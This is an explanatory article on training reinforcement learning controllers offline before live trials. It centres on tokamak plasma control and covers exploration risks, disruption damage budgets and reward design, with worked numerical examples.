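# Safe exploration on physical systems: training reinforcement learning controllers offline before live trials

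## Reinforcement learning, exploration and the tokamak

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A training program issues commands, scores the results, and adjusts the controller to make commands with good results more likely. A bad command in a game or simulation wastes only computing time, but on physical equipment it can break something. Engineers who want a learned controller for a power plant, a robot or a fusion experiment therefore tend to do most or all of the training before the controller operates the machine. Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without making errors that damage the equipment.

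The tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic device for fusion research, is difficult to control with reinforcement learning. Its plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles, can escape control within milliseconds. Operators also already have conventional controllers that work, which a learned controller would have to improve on.

### States, rewards and returns

Suppose a controller uses an electric heater to bring a tank of water to a target of 60 °C. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the temperature throughout the water, the heat stored in the heating element and the temperature of the room. A controller rarely receives the full state, only an *observation*, which here is one thermometer reading and the target. The *action* is the heater power for the next minute, and the *policy* is the rule that turns the observation into the action.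 In current work the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands of adjustable numbers, and "policy" and "controller" mean the same thing.

After each action, the controller receives a *reward*, a number that rates the result. For the tank, the reward could be minus the size of the temperature error in degrees, so the best possible reward is zero. An *episode* is one run from a starting state. It ends at a time limit, or earlier if a *termination condition* is met, such as the water reaching 95 °C.

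Training aims at the sum of rewards over an episode. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form, which weights later rewards less. For one episode the discounted return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

where r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step and γ, the *discount*, is a number between 0 and 1. Chance affects what happens, so the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average G.

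The sum matters because a step with a high reward can lead to steps with low ones. Suppose the water is at 58 °C. Full power brings it to 60 °C within a minute, but the element is then so hot that the next two minutes end at 63 °C and 62 °C. Half power gives 59, 60 and 60 °C. Full power has the higher reward in the first minute, 0 against −1, but over three minutes, with γ = 0.9, its return is 0 − 2.7 − 1.62 = −4.32, while half power's is −1.

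The discount also sets how far into the future rewards count in training. The weights in the sum add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), so a discount of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps. The length of that horizon in time depends on how often the controller acts. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller for a simulated version of the Chinese tokamak EAST with one command per millisecond, so the horizon is 100 ms. That covers the response of the coils and of the currents induced in the vessel. But plasma density responds to the gas valve over tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so part of the effect of a fuelling command falls outside the horizon. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) uses the same discount for the Swiss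 tokamak TCV, but with a command every 0.1 ms, so the horizon is only 10 ms.

Most algorithms do not wait for the end of an episode to judge an action. They learn a *value estimate*, a prediction of the return still to come. V(s) is the expected return from state s under the present policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Values at neighbouring steps have to agree with each other:

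Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γQ(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the policy's action there. When the two sides disagree on the data collected so far, the algorithm moves the left side towards the right. Many plasma controllers come from *actor–critic* algorithms, which train two networks together. The critic supplies the value estimates and the actor is the policy. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, point out a practical advantage of the split: the critic works only during training and can be large, while the actor must be small enough to run ten thousand times a second on the tokamak's control computer.

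### Exploration

A reward scores only the action taken. Suppose the tank controller tries half power early in training, and this warms the water slowly but acceptably. If the policy always takes the action with the highest value estimate, it will keep using half power, and the data will never show that a short burst of full power followed by none warms the water faster. *Exploration* means taking actions other than the one with the highest current estimate, to learn what they do.

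For a heater with a few fixed settings, the simplest exploration rule is *epsilon-greedy*. With probability ε the controller picks a setting uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest Q. With three settings and ε = 0.1, it picks the highest-rated setting in 93.3% of steps (90% because of its Q, plus a third of the 10% chosen at random) and each of the others in 3.3%. Designers often start with a large ε and shrink it as the estimates improve.

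Epsilon-greedy needs a list of actions to rank, and a tokamak coil can take any voltage within a range. TCV has 19 controlled coils. Even if each coil had only three permitted voltages, there would be 3¹⁹ combinations, about 1.16 billion. For continuous actions designers usually add Gaussian noise, random numbers from the bell-shaped normal distribution:

a = μ(o) + σ(o)ξ

Here μ(o) is the policy's preferred action given observation o, σ(o) is the width of the noise and ξ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About two thirds of the actions fall within one σ of the preferred one, and large departures are rare. By contrast, an epsilon-greedy controller usually takes its best-rated action but occasionally switches to another, which may be any action on its list.

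Plasma controllers explore with Gaussian noise. The network of Degrave and colleagues outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coil, and the training program samples each coil's voltage independently. Adishchev and colleagues also pass the sampled voltage through a function that keeps it within bounds. Both groups drop the noise after training. On the TCV tokamak, only the mean went to the coils, so the random part of the policy never acted on a real plasma.

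### Two meanings of "offline"

The *offline phase* is all the training done before the controller acts on the machine. The term covers two procedures, which differ in whether exploration is possible.

In a simulator, the policy can explore as freely as it would on the machine, and losing the plasma only ends the episode early. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies of their simulator in parallel for one to three days per controller, sometimes longer. Training in a simulator cannot remove the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how the simulator and the machine behave.

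*Offline reinforcement learning*, in the stricter sense that Levine and colleagues give it, uses a fixed set of past records produced by another controller or a human operator. The learning algorithm adds no data of its own, so there is no exploration. If the tank's logs contain only half power, the algorithm cannot learn from them what full power does. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the approach where exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible, but warns that its safety depends on how much the dataset covers.

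Some projects combine the two. Engineers use the records to fit a *dynamics model*, which predicts the machine's next state from its present state and the action, and then let the policy explore inside that model. Exploration is again harmless, but the model's predictions depend on what the records contain.

The choice between learning from records and training in a simulator depends partly on what records exist. Levine and colleagues regard the popularity of simulators in robotics as a sign that learning from records does not yet work well enough. They argue that better algorithms would make much of the work of building simulators unnecessary. Degrave and colleagues considered using TCV's archive of past experiments but doubted that it was diverse enough. Different coil voltages can produce the same plasma shape, and there are few or no records for a shape that nobody has made before. Better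 algorithms would not obviously help with this lack of records, whereas a simulator can generate data for the new shape directly.

### The tokamak

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, typically deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide at very high speed, so a reactor must heat the gas into a plasma and hold it together long enough for collisions to happen. Contact with the wall would cool and contaminate the plasma. Because its particles are charged, magnetic fields can hold them away from the wall.

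Walker, De Vries and colleagues, in *Introduction to Tokamak Plasma Control*, describe the parts common to all tokamaks. The vessel is shaped like a ring doughnut. Toroidal field coils produce a magnetic field that runs the long way round the ring. The ohmic coil, or central solenoid, passes through the hole in the middle and works like the primary winding of a transformer, with the plasma as the secondary. A steady change in the coil's current drives a current through the plasma. This *plasma current*, between a few hundred thousand and a few million amperes, heats the plasma and provides part of the field that confines it. The poloidal field coils position the plasma and shape its cross-section. For extra heating, most experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, use *neutral beams*, which are streams of fast deuterium atoms. The atoms are uncharged, so they cross the magnetic field freely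 and give up their energy in collisions inside the plasma.

One run of the machine is called a *discharge*, or shot. At DIII-D it begins with a puff of gas and a rapid change in the ohmic coil's current, which creates an electric field strong enough to turn the gas into plasma. The plasma current rises for about a second, stays level for about four and falls for one more. A learned magnetic controller usually runs only part of the discharge. On TCV, a conventional controller forms the plasma and then passes control to the policy at a set time, called the *handover*.

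Engineers describe the plasma's shape by its outermost closed magnetic surface. In a *limited* plasma, that surface touches the wall. In a *diverted* plasma, it crosses itself at an *X-point*, where the part of the field lying in the cross-section falls to zero, and two legs run from there to a part of the wall that receives the exhaust. Moving from a limited to a diverted plasma shows why a controller needs to explore. Adishchev and colleagues simulated discharges that began with a small plasma touching the inner wall, and a controller could earn a good reward just by keeping it there. To reach the diverted state, it had to prepare for a few hundred steps and then make a change that might lose the plasma. They added a reward bonus for completing the transition, and the trained controller formed a diverted plasma in 86% of 1,024 simulated test cases.

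A plasma's *elongation*, its height relative to its width, matters most for control. Tall plasmas hold their heat better, but they are vertically unstable. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* that without correction, any vertical displacement grows exponentially, as z(t) = z₀e^(λt). On TCV, Degrave and colleagues report growth rates of 150 Hz at an elongation of 1.44 and more than 1.4 kHz at 1.9. If λ is 1,400 per second, a displacement doubles in about half a millisecond, and a controller that acts every 0.1 ms can send only about five commands in that time.

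Loss of vertical control can cause a *disruption*, a sudden loss of confinement that puts heat and mechanical force on the vessel. In a single experimental campaign of 251 discharges on EXL-50U, a compact tokamak that the Chinese company ENN operates, Xing and colleagues counted 95 disruptions (38%) and attributed 77% of them to vertical displacement. They cite a survey from JET, a large European tokamak, where the disruption rate fell from about 15% to below 4% as operating scenarios improved.

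### Conventional control, and why researchers wanted something else

Before a discharge, engineers calculate the coil currents that should produce the plasma they want. Feedback loops then correct for errors in the calculation. The usual loop is a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, which adds three terms proportional to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. According to Walker and colleagues, every tokamak needs at least three loops, for plasma current, radial position and vertical position.

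Shape is harder to control because each coil affects several features of the plasma at once. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (Wai, Boyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the common solution. Engineers use a physics model to find a table of responses, T, that relates a small change in the coil currents, δI, to the resulting change in shape, δy = TδI. They then invert T to find the combination of current changes that moves one feature without changing the others.

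Suppose, for example, that a tokamak has only two coils. Each extra kiloampere in coil A moves the plasma's outer edge by 2 cm and its X-point by 1 cm, while each extra kiloampere in coil B moves the edge by 1 cm and the X-point by 2 cm. To move the edge by 3 cm without disturbing the X-point, the controller adds 2 kA to A and subtracts 1 kA from B. The edge then moves 4 − 1 = 3 cm and the X-point moves 2 − 2 = 0 cm. Engineers call such a combination a virtual circuit, and having one for each feature lets them tune a separate PID loop for each error. Real machines have 10 to 20 coils and at least as many shape quantities, and the inversion is only approximate.

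The table T holds only for plasmas close to the one for which it was computed. Suppose the plasma in the invented case changes so that coil B now moves the X-point by 3 cm per kiloampere. The same command then shifts the X-point by 1 cm in the wrong direction. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts deal with this at the British tokamak MAST Upgrade. They compute virtual circuits for a handful of reference plasmas along the planned course of the discharge and assign each set by hand to a phase. The circuits fit less and less well as the plasma departs from the plan.

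The main reason for trying reinforcement learning was to reduce this labour. Degrave and colleagues say that conventional controllers are usually effective but require substantial engineering effort for each new target shape. Tracey and colleagues add that this work also takes experimental time, and that the shape loop needs another program to estimate the plasma's boundary from magnetic measurements during the discharge. A learned policy could replace all of these components. On TCV, a single network takes 92 sensor readings and the targets as input and commands all 19 coils. The designer writes a reward for the desired shape, and the policy learns during training which voltages produce it.

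Replacing the conventional control structure has drawbacks. Wai and colleagues favour the conventional method because operators can understand and tune it. In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tracey (2023) compares the two approaches and concedes that a PID controller's settings usually have a clear relation to its performance, while the learned controller is a black box. Tracey also notes that the PID's integral term nominally removes any lasting error, which a learned policy is not guaranteed to do. In a simulated test by Xing and colleagues, a learned vertical controller accumulated about twice the time-weighted error of a PID, though it used less coil voltage. When they added an integral term to the learned controller, its error fell to less than half the PID's. Amorisco and colleagues were more cautious, keeping the conventional controller and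 using neural networks only to recompute the virtual circuits about every five milliseconds.

Xing and colleagues report that most tokamaks still use PID control, or something close to it, as their operating baseline. Learned policies have controlled plasmas on several machines, including TCV, DIII-D and EXL-50U. They are appealing because they reduce design effort, but only if there is somewhere to do the trial and error. A tokamak produces only a few seconds of plasma at a time, and Tracey describes training on hardware as "Impractical" in one slide.

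## Why random exploration is dangerous on a real machine

Exploration poses little danger in the water tank. One minute at the wrong heater setting changes the temperature by a few degrees, and a thermostat can cut the power long before the water boils. To judge whether exploration is as safe on another machine, an engineer needs to know how fast errors grow, whether they can be corrected in time, how many trials the policy needs, and how much damage each failure does.

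### Safe, critical and supercritical states

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), wanted to use reinforcement learning on industrial plants and classified states by whether the plant can still escape damage. They call a step from one state to the next *fatal* if its reward falls below a safety threshold, τ. An action is fatal if it has any chance of producing such a step. They then define three kinds of state:

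- In a *supercritical* state, no policy can guarantee that a fatal step will never follow.
- In a *critical* state, some policy can still guarantee this, but at least one available action is fatal or might lead to a supercritical state.
- In a *safe* state, no available action is fatal or might lead to a supercritical state.

A supercritical state can look harmless. Hans and colleagues show this with a simplified gas turbine. The operator wants as much power as possible, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. The state consists of the fuel level f, between 0 and 1, and the humming h. At each step the controller lowers f by 0.05, keeps it or raises it by 0.05. If f′ is the new fuel level, the new humming is

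h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

so strong humming grows while the fuel level is above 0.5 and fades below it. The reward is

r = 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)²

and any reward below −1 is fatal.

Suppose the turbine has reached f = 0.9 and h = 3. The reward there is 2.9, far above the average of 1.17 that the best policy earns. But even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step, the humming rises to 5.1, 8.2 and 12.2 over the next three steps, and the rewards fall to 1.9, 0 and −3.6. Every other sequence of actions produces more humming, so a fatal step is certain within three steps. At this fuel level, the controller can return to safety only if the humming is below about 0.7.

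Epsilon-greedy exploration is unsafe on such a machine because it draws its random action from the whole list, and a fatal action is as likely as a safe one. Suppose a controller spends 1,000 steps in critical states where one of the three actions is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. With ε = 0.01, it takes the bad action by chance with probability 0.01/3 at each step. The probability that it does so at least once is

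1 − (1 − 0.01/3)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

Cutting ε to 0.001 lowers this to 28%, but the controller then explores a tenth as often. Gaussian noise has the same weakness, although it makes large departures rare. A controller may also be unsafe when it takes its best-rated action. Training maximises the average return, and as Hans and colleagues point out, the policy with the highest return may accept some risk of damage.

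Their remedy combines a *safety function* with a *backup policy*. Before the controller tries an action, the safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the backup policy took over afterwards. The backup policy leads the machine from unfamiliar states back to known safe ones, and an existing conventional controller can serve as the backup policy if it acts safely. Exploration also has to begin in a safe state. On the simulated turbine, the controller used this scheme to explore most of the safe region without a fatal step, and the resulting policies earned average rewards between 1.13 and 1.17.

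However, the turbine had only two state variables and no randomness. Hans and colleagues left machines with many variables, and errors in the safety function, as open problems. The safety function is especially difficult because engineers can rarely write one in advance. The controller has to learn it from exploration data, and it has the least data at the start. Later methods for restricting exploration on the machine face the same problem.

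### How long a plasma leaves for a correction

A backup policy is useful only if it can act before the machine becomes supercritical. On TCV, the controller sends 10,000 commands a second. With ε = 0.01, about 100 of them would be random, or one every 10 ms on average.

Degrave and colleagues estimated the growth rate of their tallest plasma, about 1,400 per second, from the simulator's equations, linearised around the reconstructed plasma. TCV's vessel is 1.5 m high, so its half-height is 750 mm. If nothing corrects a displacement of 1 mm, and it keeps growing exponentially, it reaches 750 mm after

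t = ln(750)/1,400 ≈ 4.7 ms

That is 47 commands, which is a generous estimate because it assumes the centre of the plasma travels the full 75 cm, while the edge of a tall plasma is much closer to the wall. With 5 cm of clearance, the time falls to 2.8 ms, or 28 commands. The plasma also becomes supercritical before it touches anything, meaning it moves so fast that the coils cannot stop it from hitting the wall even at full voltage.

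Displacements grow more slowly in other plasmas. At the growth rate of 150 per second for TCV's less elongated plasma, the same 1 mm displacement takes 26 ms to reach 5 cm. SPARC is a compact tokamak with a very strong magnetic field, being built by the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems. Riccardo (2022), in *Disruption Loads in SPARC*, puts its vertical growth rate between 50 and 62.5 per second, so the displacement would take 63 to 78 ms. A controller would therefore have more time to react on SPARC than on TCV, but a failure there would be far more serious.

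### What a random command does

A single random command is less dangerous than it sounds, even though one comes every 10 ms and the plasma can hit the wall within 5 ms. The policy sets the voltages on the coils, while the magnetic field depends on their currents. In a coil with inductance L and negligible resistance, a voltage V changes the current at the rate V/L. If full voltage takes 50 ms to raise the current from zero to its limit, one random command, which lasts 0.1 ms, can change the current by at most 0.2% of that limit. The controller then has about 99 commands, on average, to undo the effect before the next random one.

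Random commands would seriously threaten the plasma only if many came in a row. With ε = 0.01, the chance that 47 consecutive commands are all random is 0.01⁴⁷, or 10⁻⁹⁴, so a controller that already works well would probably survive this much epsilon-greedy exploration. But even a brief command can cause trouble in equipment that does not smooth it out. Degrave and colleagues found that TCV's power supplies can stick at zero current for an extended period if the controller requests too little voltage while a coil's current is changing direction.

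Counting random commands is also a poor way to compare machines, because commands last longer on some machines than on others. Char, Abbate and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control*, trained a controller for DIII-D's neutral beams that sends a request roughly every 10 ms. With the same ε, it would make about one random request a second, but each would last 100 times as long as a voltage command on TCV.

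An untrained policy is much more dangerous than occasional random commands. With ε = 0.01, 99% of its commands come from its value estimates, which are arbitrary at the start of training. When the plasma begins to move, nothing pushes it back, and the discharge is likely to end within milliseconds of the handover. Training in a simulator does not always prevent an early failure. Slides from a 2023 talk about the experiments of Degrave and colleagues label one TCV discharge "0.024s real time" and a later one "0.55s real time", apparently how long each plasma survived.

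The same smoothing that makes brief random commands tolerable also makes them uninformative. If the controller adds Gaussian noise with a width of a tenth of full voltage, one noisy command typically changes the current in the coil above by 0.02% of its limit. When the noise is independent at each step, the changes partly cancel, and their typical sum grows with the square root of the number of commands, reaching 0.2% of the limit after 100 commands. If the noise kept the same sign and size throughout, the sum would be 2%.

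A change of 0.2% may be too small to distinguish from sensor error, in which case the training program learns little about what the coil does. A designer could hold each random voltage for longer to produce a clearer effect, but this would move the plasma further, and the plasma might not come back. Wide noise has a similar effect, even if it is independent at each step. Tracey and colleagues report that random actions during training took their simulated plasmas to "the limits of physical plausibility", which in the simulator only made the equations slower to solve.

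Small, brief disturbances would also not be enough for harder tasks, such as moving from a limited to a diverted plasma. When Tracey and colleagues trained a controller to do this, its score rose smoothly to about 80 out of 100 and then stopped improving. The controller usually took several days of training to discover the transition.

### How much experience training needs

Even if a tokamak could survive every failed discharge, it would not produce enough discharges for training. Tracey and colleagues trained with 1,000 copies of their simulator. A typical simulation step takes about two seconds on one processor core, so a one-second discharge with 10,000 steps takes about five hours to simulate. Together the copies complete about 200 simulated discharges an hour, or about 14,400 in three days. Training takes days for simple tasks and weeks for complicated ones.

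According to Char and colleagues, DIII-D has run more than 100,000 discharges since 1986. It averaged about 2,700 a year up to 2023, when they published their paper. At this rate, 14,400 discharges would take more than five years.

This estimate is rough and combines figures from two machines. The simulator models TCV, while DIII-D's discharges last several seconds and its average includes periods when it was not running. Many simulated discharges also end early, so the true number of discharges in three days is probably higher. Even if the estimate were about 100 times too high, the training would still take three weeks at DIII-D's average rate.

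Char and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning methods usually need millions of samples, though a more sample-efficient algorithm could need fewer. TCV's controller issues 10,000 commands per second, so a million samples require 100 seconds of plasma. An untrained policy that loses the plasma after 5 ms collects only 50 samples per discharge and would need 20,000 discharges to reach a million. Degrave and colleagues recognise this problem when they consider learning without a simulator, noting that collecting useful data already requires a good policy.

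### What a disruption does

On a real tokamak, many of those failed discharges would end in disruptions. Eidietis (2021) divides a disruption into three stages. In the *thermal quench*, the plasma suddenly loses its heat, which can damage the surfaces that receive it. In the *current quench*, the plasma current dies away because the cooled plasma has a much higher electrical resistance. The falling current induces currents in the vessel and its components, and the magnetic field then exerts large forces on them. The falling current also creates an electric field that can accelerate some of the plasma's electrons close to the speed of light, and these *runaway electrons* make up the third stage.

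Operators try to soften a disruption by injecting a large amount of gas or frozen pellets, so that the plasma radiates its heat over the whole wall. This *mitigation* also changes the speed of the current quench. Riccardo explains that a fast quench puts the largest loads on components inside the vessel, while a slow one puts them on the vessel itself. SPARC's engineers planned for quenches between 3.2 and 40 ms. For ITER, the much larger international tokamak under construction in France, *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models* (2026) gives an acceptable range of 50 to 150 ms at the full plasma current of 15 million amperes (MA).

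When the plasma collapses, SPARC's vessel has to withstand a net vertical force of 26 meganewtons, about the weight of 2,650 tonnes. If the plasma also becomes lopsided, Riccardo calculates a sideways force of 12 to 16 meganewtons. The largest sideways force recorded at JET was about 3.5 meganewtons.

Runaway electrons penetrate much further into a surface than ordinary plasma particles, which stop within a thousandth of a millimetre, and they heat the material from inside. *Runaway electron-induced plasma facing component damage in tokamaks* (Ratynskaia, Hoelzl et al., 2025) collects the evidence from past and present machines. On JET, runaways deposited their energy about 2 mm deep in beryllium tiles and melted some of them. On FTU, an Italian tokamak, solid debris flew off at about 1 km/s and made craters in nearby components. The French tokamak Tore Supra had a water leak.

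Ratynskaia and colleagues found no direct damage to TCV's carbon wall, despite many experiments with runaway currents above 250,000 amperes. The impacts typically raised the surface temperature by only 50 to 100 °C. The only documented damage was to a measuring probe that stuck out about 1 cm beyond the neighbouring tiles. Control of the plasma failed during two consecutive discharges, the plasma and its runaway beam moved upwards, and the beam melted part of the probe. An exploring controller could easily cause the same kind of vertical movement, but the damage on TCV would probably be modest.

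Large runaway beams are also fairly easy to avoid on present machines. After JET replaced its carbon wall with a metal one, only two of about 7,000 discharges up to 2014 produced unintended runaways. They will be harder to avoid on ITER because its plasma current is much higher. Runaway electrons knock other electrons to high speed, and those accelerate still more. The size of this *avalanche* grows exponentially with the plasma current. Ratynskaia and colleagues estimate that each additional megaampere of lost plasma current multiplies the runaway current by about ten. The experiments of Degrave and colleagues used plasma currents of at most 0.15 MA, compared with ITER's 15 MA.

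In simulations at ITER's current, total amplification is between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁶. Even at the lower figure, an initial runaway current of a hundredth of an ampere could grow into a beam of several megaamperes. *Status of R&D for ITER Disruption Loads, Disruption Mitigation* (2014) estimates that up to 300 megajoules of magnetic energy could end up in the runaways under some circumstances. In simulations cited by Ratynskaia and colleagues, 0.15 to 0.2 megajoules on one tungsten wall panel melts it to a depth of 0.5 to 1.5 mm. Heat could also reach the joint between the tungsten and its cooling system and cause a water leak. Ratynskaia and colleagues conclude that "even a handful of such events may not be tolerable".

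This damage may be preventable. In experiments at JET from 2019, injecting deuterium into a runaway beam made it spread out when it ended, and the heat on the wall was barely measurable. Whether this will work at ITER's scale is uncertain, partly because a new avalanche could follow the end of the first beam. The problem extends to planned power plants. *Effect of scrape-off losses and current flattening on runaway electron dynamics* (2026) cites modelling of one, ARC, in which runaway beams of about a megaampere persisted.

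### How many disruptions a machine can take

A research tokamak can often continue operating after a disruption. When Char and colleagues tested their beam controller on DIII-D, discharge 191611 ended in a disruption, and they reported further tests from the same session in discharges 191614 and 191616. Research on such a machine normally includes occasional disruptions, but not thousands in a row.

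According to Riccardo, SPARC's designers planned for 13,000 discharges and required the machine to withstand 1,800 mitigated and 300 unmitigated disruptions at full current. That allows disruptions in 16% of discharges, including unmitigated ones in 2.3%. SPARC's wall has no active cooling, so a damaged panel cannot leak coolant, and Riccardo expects the wall to deteriorate gently. The allowance is generous partly because the loads are so severe; *MHD stability and disruptions in the SPARC tokamak* (2020) describes them as comparable to ITER's and in some cases higher.

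Training would soon use up this allowance. The 1,000 simulators of Tracey and colleagues complete 4,800 discharges a day. If every one ended in a disruption, as might happen with an untrained policy, they would reach SPARC's lifetime total of 2,100 in ten and a half hours. If none of the disruptions were mitigated, they would reach the limit for unmitigated disruptions in an hour and a half. Disruptions at low current would count for less, since SPARC's operators plan to take the actual current into account. But a controller trained only at low current would still have to learn how the plasma behaves at full current.

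ITER can tolerate far fewer failures. *Plasma disruption management in ITER* (Lehnen, 2016) proposes a budget that accounts for the wear each disruption causes, including metal fatigue and wall erosion. Lehnen says that as the current and stored energy increase, the disruption rate has to fall to about 1% of discharges. Mitigation has to succeed in about 95% of thermal quenches and 99% of current quenches. These targets allow an unmitigated thermal quench about once in 2,000 discharges and an unmitigated current quench about once in 10,000.

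ITER's operators plan to learn how the machine behaves in disruptions using equipment they can risk damaging. Loarte, Pitts and colleagues (2025) describe a first phase of operation that will bring the plasma current up to 15 MA and put the mitigation system into service before experiments with deuterium and tritium begin. Ratynskaia and colleagues explain that a temporary wall without water cooling will take the place of the final one during this phase. The divertor, the part of the wall that receives the exhaust, will already have water cooling, so operators will still have to keep runaway electrons away from it.

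The severity of a failure is therefore the strongest reason to avoid random exploration on ITER and SPARC, while on TCV the strongest reasons are the speed of the plasma and the number of trials. Some balloons and robots can tolerate much more exploration because they fail slowly or with little damage. Training offline prevents the disruptions that a policy would cause while it learns, but the policy may still cause disruptions afterwards. Degrave and colleagues warn that their trained controllers are not guaranteed to avoid them. For a tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock, an automatic system that intervenes when the machine leaves its permitted limits.

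## Writing the objective for a physical controller

During training, the algorithm compares policies only by the rewards they earn. If the designer leaves a goal out of the reward, the finished controller will meet that goal only by luck or because doing so helps with another goal. *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Felici, 2022) lists 18 reward components for the TCV tokamak. Some describe the plasma, such as its current, position, elongation and number of X-points, and others describe the equipment, such as the difference between the currents in the two ohmic coils.

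Errors in the plasma's current and shape have different units, but the algorithm needs a single number at every step. The designer has to decide how many amperes of error in the current are as bad as a centimetre of error in the shape. Felici says that after some trial and error, the team found one reward function that worked for most cases.

### From errors to a single reward

Degrave and colleagues build the reward in stages. At each time step, the training program calculates the difference between each simulated quantity and its target. For the target shape, it merges the distances at 32 points into one error. A nonlinear function then converts each error into a score between 0 and 1, and another function combines the scores, giving more weight to the important ones. The program scales the result so that one second of perfect control gives a reward of 100. At 10,000 commands a second,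 the maximum reward per command is 0.01.

Tracey and colleagues convert errors to scores with a function they call SoftPlus. The designer chooses two error values, *good* and *bad*. For an error x,

u = (x − good) / (bad − good)

SoftPlus(x) = min(1, 2σ(ζu)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and ζ = −ln 19 ≈ −2.94

With this ζ, the formula simplifies to 2/(1 + 19ᵘ), capped at 1. The score is 1 when the error is at or below *good*, 0.1 when it equals *bad*, and close to 0 when it is much larger. (The paper prints the scaling with its two ends swapped, but its text gives these values. Elsewhere, "softplus" usually means a different function, ln(1 + eˣ).)

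Suppose the plasma's boundary is 2 cm from its target. In the original TCV reward, *good* is 0.5 cm and *bad* is 5 cm. The error is a third of the way from *good* to *bad*, so it scores 2/(1 + 19^(1/3)), or about 0.55. Tracey and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, with *good* at 0 cm and *bad* at 2.5 cm. The same error is then 80% of the way to *bad* and scores 0.17.

To combine the scores x₁, x₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, …, they use

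SmoothMax = Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ)

The parameter α determines how much the lowest score dominates. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary weighted mean, and when α is far below zero it gives nearly the lowest score. A positive α would emphasise the highest score, which is unsuitable here, so the formula's name is misleading. *Wasserstein Policy Optimization* (2025), which trains on one of the same TCV tasks, calls the version with negative α SmoothMin.

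Suppose the shape scores 0.55 and the plasma current scores 0.9, with equal weights and α = −5. The exponential factors are e^(−2.75) for the shape and e^(−4.5) for the current, so the shape receives about 85% of the total weight. The combined score is about 0.60, compared with about 0.72 for a plain mean. If the controller improves the shape score by 0.1, the combined score rises by about 0.1, twice as much as under the plain mean.

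A plain mean also makes it easier to neglect one goal completely. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) uses an equally weighted average of three scores, for plasma current, radial position and vertical position. If two scores were perfect and the third were 0, the average would still be 0.67, while SmoothMax with α = −5 would give 0.01. However, an average rewards progress on every quantity from the start of training. It may be adequate when there are few goals and missing one of them badly would soon end the plasma anyway.

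With SmoothMax, improving one score can lower the combined score. If the plasma-current score in the example rises from 0.9 to 1 while the shape score stays at 0.55, the combined score falls from 0.60 to 0.59, because the current score's loss of weight has more effect than its improvement. This happens to any score that is more than 1/|α| (0.2 when α is −5) above the combined value. The effect is small and ends once the worst score catches up. A geometric mean, which Degrave and colleagues used as an alternative, also emphasises the worst score but rises whenever any score rises.

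### How strict to make the reward

In principle, the stricter and looser rewards have nearly the same best policy, because both give the highest score to the smallest error. But the algorithm has to reach that policy through small improvements, and the shape of the reward determines which improvements it can detect.

Tracey and colleagues first tested this on a simple task in the simulator, holding a low-elongation plasma in the shape it had at the handover. With the original reward, the average shape error over five training runs was 0.567 cm. The original reward gives an error of that size a score of about 0.98, so the policy had almost nothing to gain from greater accuracy. The stricter reward gives the same error a score of only 0.68. Training with the stricter reward cut the average shape error to 0.201 cm and the error in the plasma current from 0.353% to 0.238%.

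They then tried a harder task, the *snowflake*, a plasma with two X-points close together, which spreads the exhaust over more parts of the wall. The controller first has to form the two X-points some distance apart and then bring them together. This time only the score for the X-points' positions became stricter. The results are again averages over five training runs:

| Training | Plasma current error | Shape error | X-point error |
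|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.848% | 1.122 cm | 0.669 cm |
| Stricter reward from the start | 6.143% | 4.536 cm | 1.199 cm |
| Original reward, then stricter reward | 0.717% | 0.845 cm | 0.289 cm |
| Original reward, then more of the same | 0.502% | 0.723 cm | 0.541 cm |

When trained with the stricter reward from the start, the policy usually failed to bring the second X-point to the right place, because that reward gives almost no credit for small improvements far from the target. If the policy moves an X-point from 10 cm to 9 cm away from its target, the score rises by about 0.004 under the original reward but only about 0.00003 under the stricter one. Tracey and colleagues add that a strongly negative α makes this worse. The combined reward then depends almost entirely on the X-point score, so it barely rises when the policy makes progress on the rest of the shape, which might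 have helped it discover the snowflake.

Training in two stages avoided this problem. The policy first learned to form the snowflake under the original reward, then trained further under the stricter one, which reduced the X-point error by 57%. Some of this improvement came from the extra training, since the reduction was 47% relative to a policy given the same extra training under the original reward. The two-stage policy was slightly less accurate in shape and plasma current than this comparison policy, though the differences were not statistically significant.

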